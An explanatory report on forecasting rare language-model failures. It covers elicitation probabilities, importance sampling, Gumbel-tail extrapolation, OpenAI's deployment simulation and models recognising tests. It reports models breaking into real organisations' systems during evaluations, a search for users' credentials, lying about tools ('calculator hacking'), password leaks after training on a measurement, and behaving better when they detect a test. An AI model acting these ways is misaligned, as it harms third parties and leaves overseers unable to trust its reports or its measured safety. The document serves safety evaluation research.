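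OpenAI has since changed its policy, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This removes the need to estimate the chance of an accident while it may be developing, but leads to more unnecessary pauses. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models came with weaker warnings. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The earliest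 incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The January break-in could have been a warning for the later ones, but nobody knew about it. The warnings Anthropic did have were the milder cases of recklessness in its earlier assessments, such as one model's search for users' credentials.

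Anthropic knows how many runs it searched, while the public registries have no such total. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because most of the transcripts in the larger search came from situations where a break-in was much less likely. Applying either rate to a new system would require knowing how often that system would be in the dangerous situation.

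Anthropic also rebuilt part of the situation to see how often its models would repeat the behaviour. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one reconstruction. Two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for a real network.

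## Forecasting rare failures before release

Anthropic rebuilt part of the situation and ran its models through it many times to see how often they would repeat a break-in. Developers can also test ordinary prompts repeatedly, before anything has gone wrong. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply in a test may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a single response to it shows a specified behaviour, such as explaining how to make a poison.

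Suppose two prompts each get one safe reply in a test. On average, the first produces a failure once in a thousand tries and the second once in a billion. Both get the same score, but if people send each prompt a million times, the first will cause about 1,000 failures and the second almost certainly none.

### Repeating the same prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. They first recorded the reply each model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

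| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge graded the replies, and there were so many that even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, though its error rate may differ between models.

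Small failure probabilities matter because models answer so many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, and notes that this number can differ by an order of magnitude between models with similar benchmark scores. The overall risk can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

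### Estimating a small probability

An evaluator can calculate the elicitation probability of one exact sentence without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. This takes little compute, but it misses all other wordings of the same thing. Sampling covers all wordings, but measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million replies.

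Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful reply the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of replies, estimates the original model's failure probability. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten, so that each harmful reply has a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version contains about 50 harmful ones, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives the correct 0.0001, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing any failures. Real weights vary from reply to reply, so the saving is smaller in practice.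 Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires.

The weighting adds no bias as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some kind of harmful reply, most estimates will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

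A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance with the most effective rewording. Evaluators therefore need to know how elicitation probabilities vary across the prompts people might send, and especially how high they get.

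### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment. They first convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores never leads to an impossible probability.

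Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, which road researchers also use to estimate crash rates from near misses. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, which stays below ψ with probability exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)). Here μ sets the distribution's position and β its spread. For large ψ, the chance of exceeding ψ is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β). The logarithm of this is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

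Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print this equation with the opposite sign on b. We convert a score Q back into a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, and a line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68), or about −0.72, and p is about 0.13. With the sign as printed, p would be 0.99.

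Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, two thirds in this example.

| Number of prompts | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.04 if the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and 0.29 if it had a probability of 0.02. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

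### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test involved instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers then measured the probability that each of four models would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

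The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

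Errors were much smaller when the behaviour was more common. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each prompt and checked them for a key ingredient or technique. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast correctly warned of this 75% of the time. Another experiment gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 90,000 sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer were more accurate still. But forecasts of the share of instructions that would make it choose such an answer more than half the time were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it would do in a real task.

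In all these tests, the evaluation prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and there were at most 1,000 times as many later prompts as evaluation prompts. A popular model may receive a million times as many prompts as its developer tested, from people who change their approach when it fails.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

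The analysis separates chance error from two kinds of bias. One bias appears when the true tail curves away from the straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The other appears when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no such prompts, and the line might then predict that the highest probability among 100,000 deployment prompts will be 0.13. About ten of those prompts would use the trick, so the true highest probability would be about 0.9. Measuring the original 1,000 prompts more precisely would not correct the forecast, because none of them uses the trick.

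Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Their experiments also show the danger of rewarding a measurement. They trained a small model, which had to keep a password secret, to reduce the forecast's error. Without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method, which ignores any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk, reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

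Even then, the model might have learned to keep the password out of the first word, which was all the score measured, and to leak it later in the reply. The researchers therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies in a harder version of the game. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 of them, 170 of those after the start of the reply, while the trained model never leaked it.

### Replaying real conversations

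A developer with an existing product can get a more representative set of prompts from its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate search looks for new ones. After release, the same graders measure the rates in real conversations, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

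This method needs no formula to convert test scores into real rates, but it needs a lot of data. If 10 in every 100,000 replies fail, a replay of 200,000 conversations contains about 20 failures and measures the rate to within about 22%. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

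The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes such tests as deliberately difficult and built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes, for 27 predictions per method. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

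The comparison covers only 13 cases. The two methods disagreed on five of them, and deployment simulation was right each time. But three of those five concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the hard prompts, so they could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Nine of the 13 cases also come from earlier releases that the researchers analysed afterwards.

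### Forecasting the size of the rate

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. The table gives six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Deployment simulation | Hard prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
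| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | Not covered | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | Not covered | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

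Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than deployment simulation. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour selected this way. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change.

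The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. They later corrected errors in the data for both baselines. In the corrected analysis, deployment simulation beat the hard prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold, but the researchers made the corrections after seeing the results, so they don't treat the analysis as a confirmatory test.

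The largest errors came mostly from the replay software. The researchers found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the software or from chance. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

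Deployment simulation can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. It was the only important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer ones.

### What sets of hard prompts measure

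Hard prompts are attractive because they produce many failures. If a model fails on 10% of them, 1,000 prompts measure that failure rate with a relative error of about 10%. Measuring a real-world rate of 10 per 100,000 equally precisely takes about a million replies. For the same effort, hard prompts give estimates with much lower relative variance, but the bias of those estimates depends on how people chose the prompts.

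Suppose models A and B each fail on 1% of ordinary prompts, but mostly on different ones. If a developer builds a test from A's failures, A fails all of it and B fails about 1%. B looks a hundred times safer, although the two models are equally safe in use. A test built from past failures also misses new weaknesses on prompts that earlier models handled well. A developer who trains on prompts similar to those in the test can improve the score without fixing those weaknesses.

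The failure rate on hard prompts can move in the opposite direction to the rate in real conversations. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Deployment simulation correctly predicted that the real rate would fall.

Converting a hard-prompt score into a real rate is less reliable still. For each behaviour, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the two in three earlier models, and three points are very few for estimating a line. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

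Hard prompts are useful for finding out whether a severe failure can happen, since a random sample might never include the circumstances that trigger it. But they are a poor basis for claiming that one model will cause less harm than another in ordinary use.

### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators can't usually see a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

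In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, so it contains few situations where an agent could misbehave in these ways.

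Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's automated auditing tool Petri had also scored, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, so the agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks. Or common faults, such as making up facts, might largely determine both rankings, in which case a good score from either method would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

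### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies in use, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test prompts. The measured failure rate will be about 1 in 100,000, and running more tests will not bring it closer to the true rate.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests. Using a monitor, they also found reasoning about how someone would judge or supervise the model's work in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking.

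These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations. When a developer replays conversations to test a new model, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that how much a conversation looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it, even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. The differences were clearest between models from different companies, so replaying conversations from an earlier version of the same company's model may be less of a problem.

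Models are getting better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues showed twelve models a mixture of test and real transcripts. For a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, the probability that a model rated the test as more test-like ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across models, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition.

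Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss many cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activations of six models. A simple measurement of those activations distinguished tests from ordinary prompts fairly well, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it suspected a test. The activations may partly reflect the prompts' style, so they don't prove that the models believed they were being tested.

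Models' ability to recognise tests already limits what evaluators can conclude about the newest models. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the evaluation group Apollo as saying that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that test recognition limits its alignment results, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

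Weaker monitoring affects deployment simulation too, because the graders rely on a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. The same graders measure failure rates before and after release, so a failure they can't detect will be missing from both rates, and the forecast will still appear accurate.

### Tools and changing users

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

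The researchers measured realism by showing a model one real session and one simulated session and asking which was real. At first, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had improved the simulator specifically to fool this kind of judge, so a more capable model might still notice the difference. The original session also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different approach.

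Tool errors can make a model suspect that it is being tested. A reply to a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this happens in both real and replayed conversations, for example when a file has changed since the model last read it. Removing all such errors to make a test less suspicious would also make it less realistic, and the test would miss misbehaviour that unexpected errors provoke.

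Users change as well. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations should help, but people give a more capable model longer and riskier tasks, which are rare in old conversations. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it could miss failures that develop over hours, as some did in the model that OpenAI paused in 2026.

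### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. By the rule of three, if a million replays produced no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day.

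Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correcting for that selection. A developer could also estimate elicitation probabilities for the replayed prompts and extend their tail with the Gumbel method. These prompts would be more realistic than the invented ones Jones and colleagues mostly used. The forecast would still be too low if the sample missed the most dangerous kind of prompt.

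Replaying more old conversations can't reveal a failure that requires an ability or tool the earlier model didn't have. To find those failures, developers still have to imagine how the new model could cause harm and build tests for it, even though the model may recognise that it is being tested.
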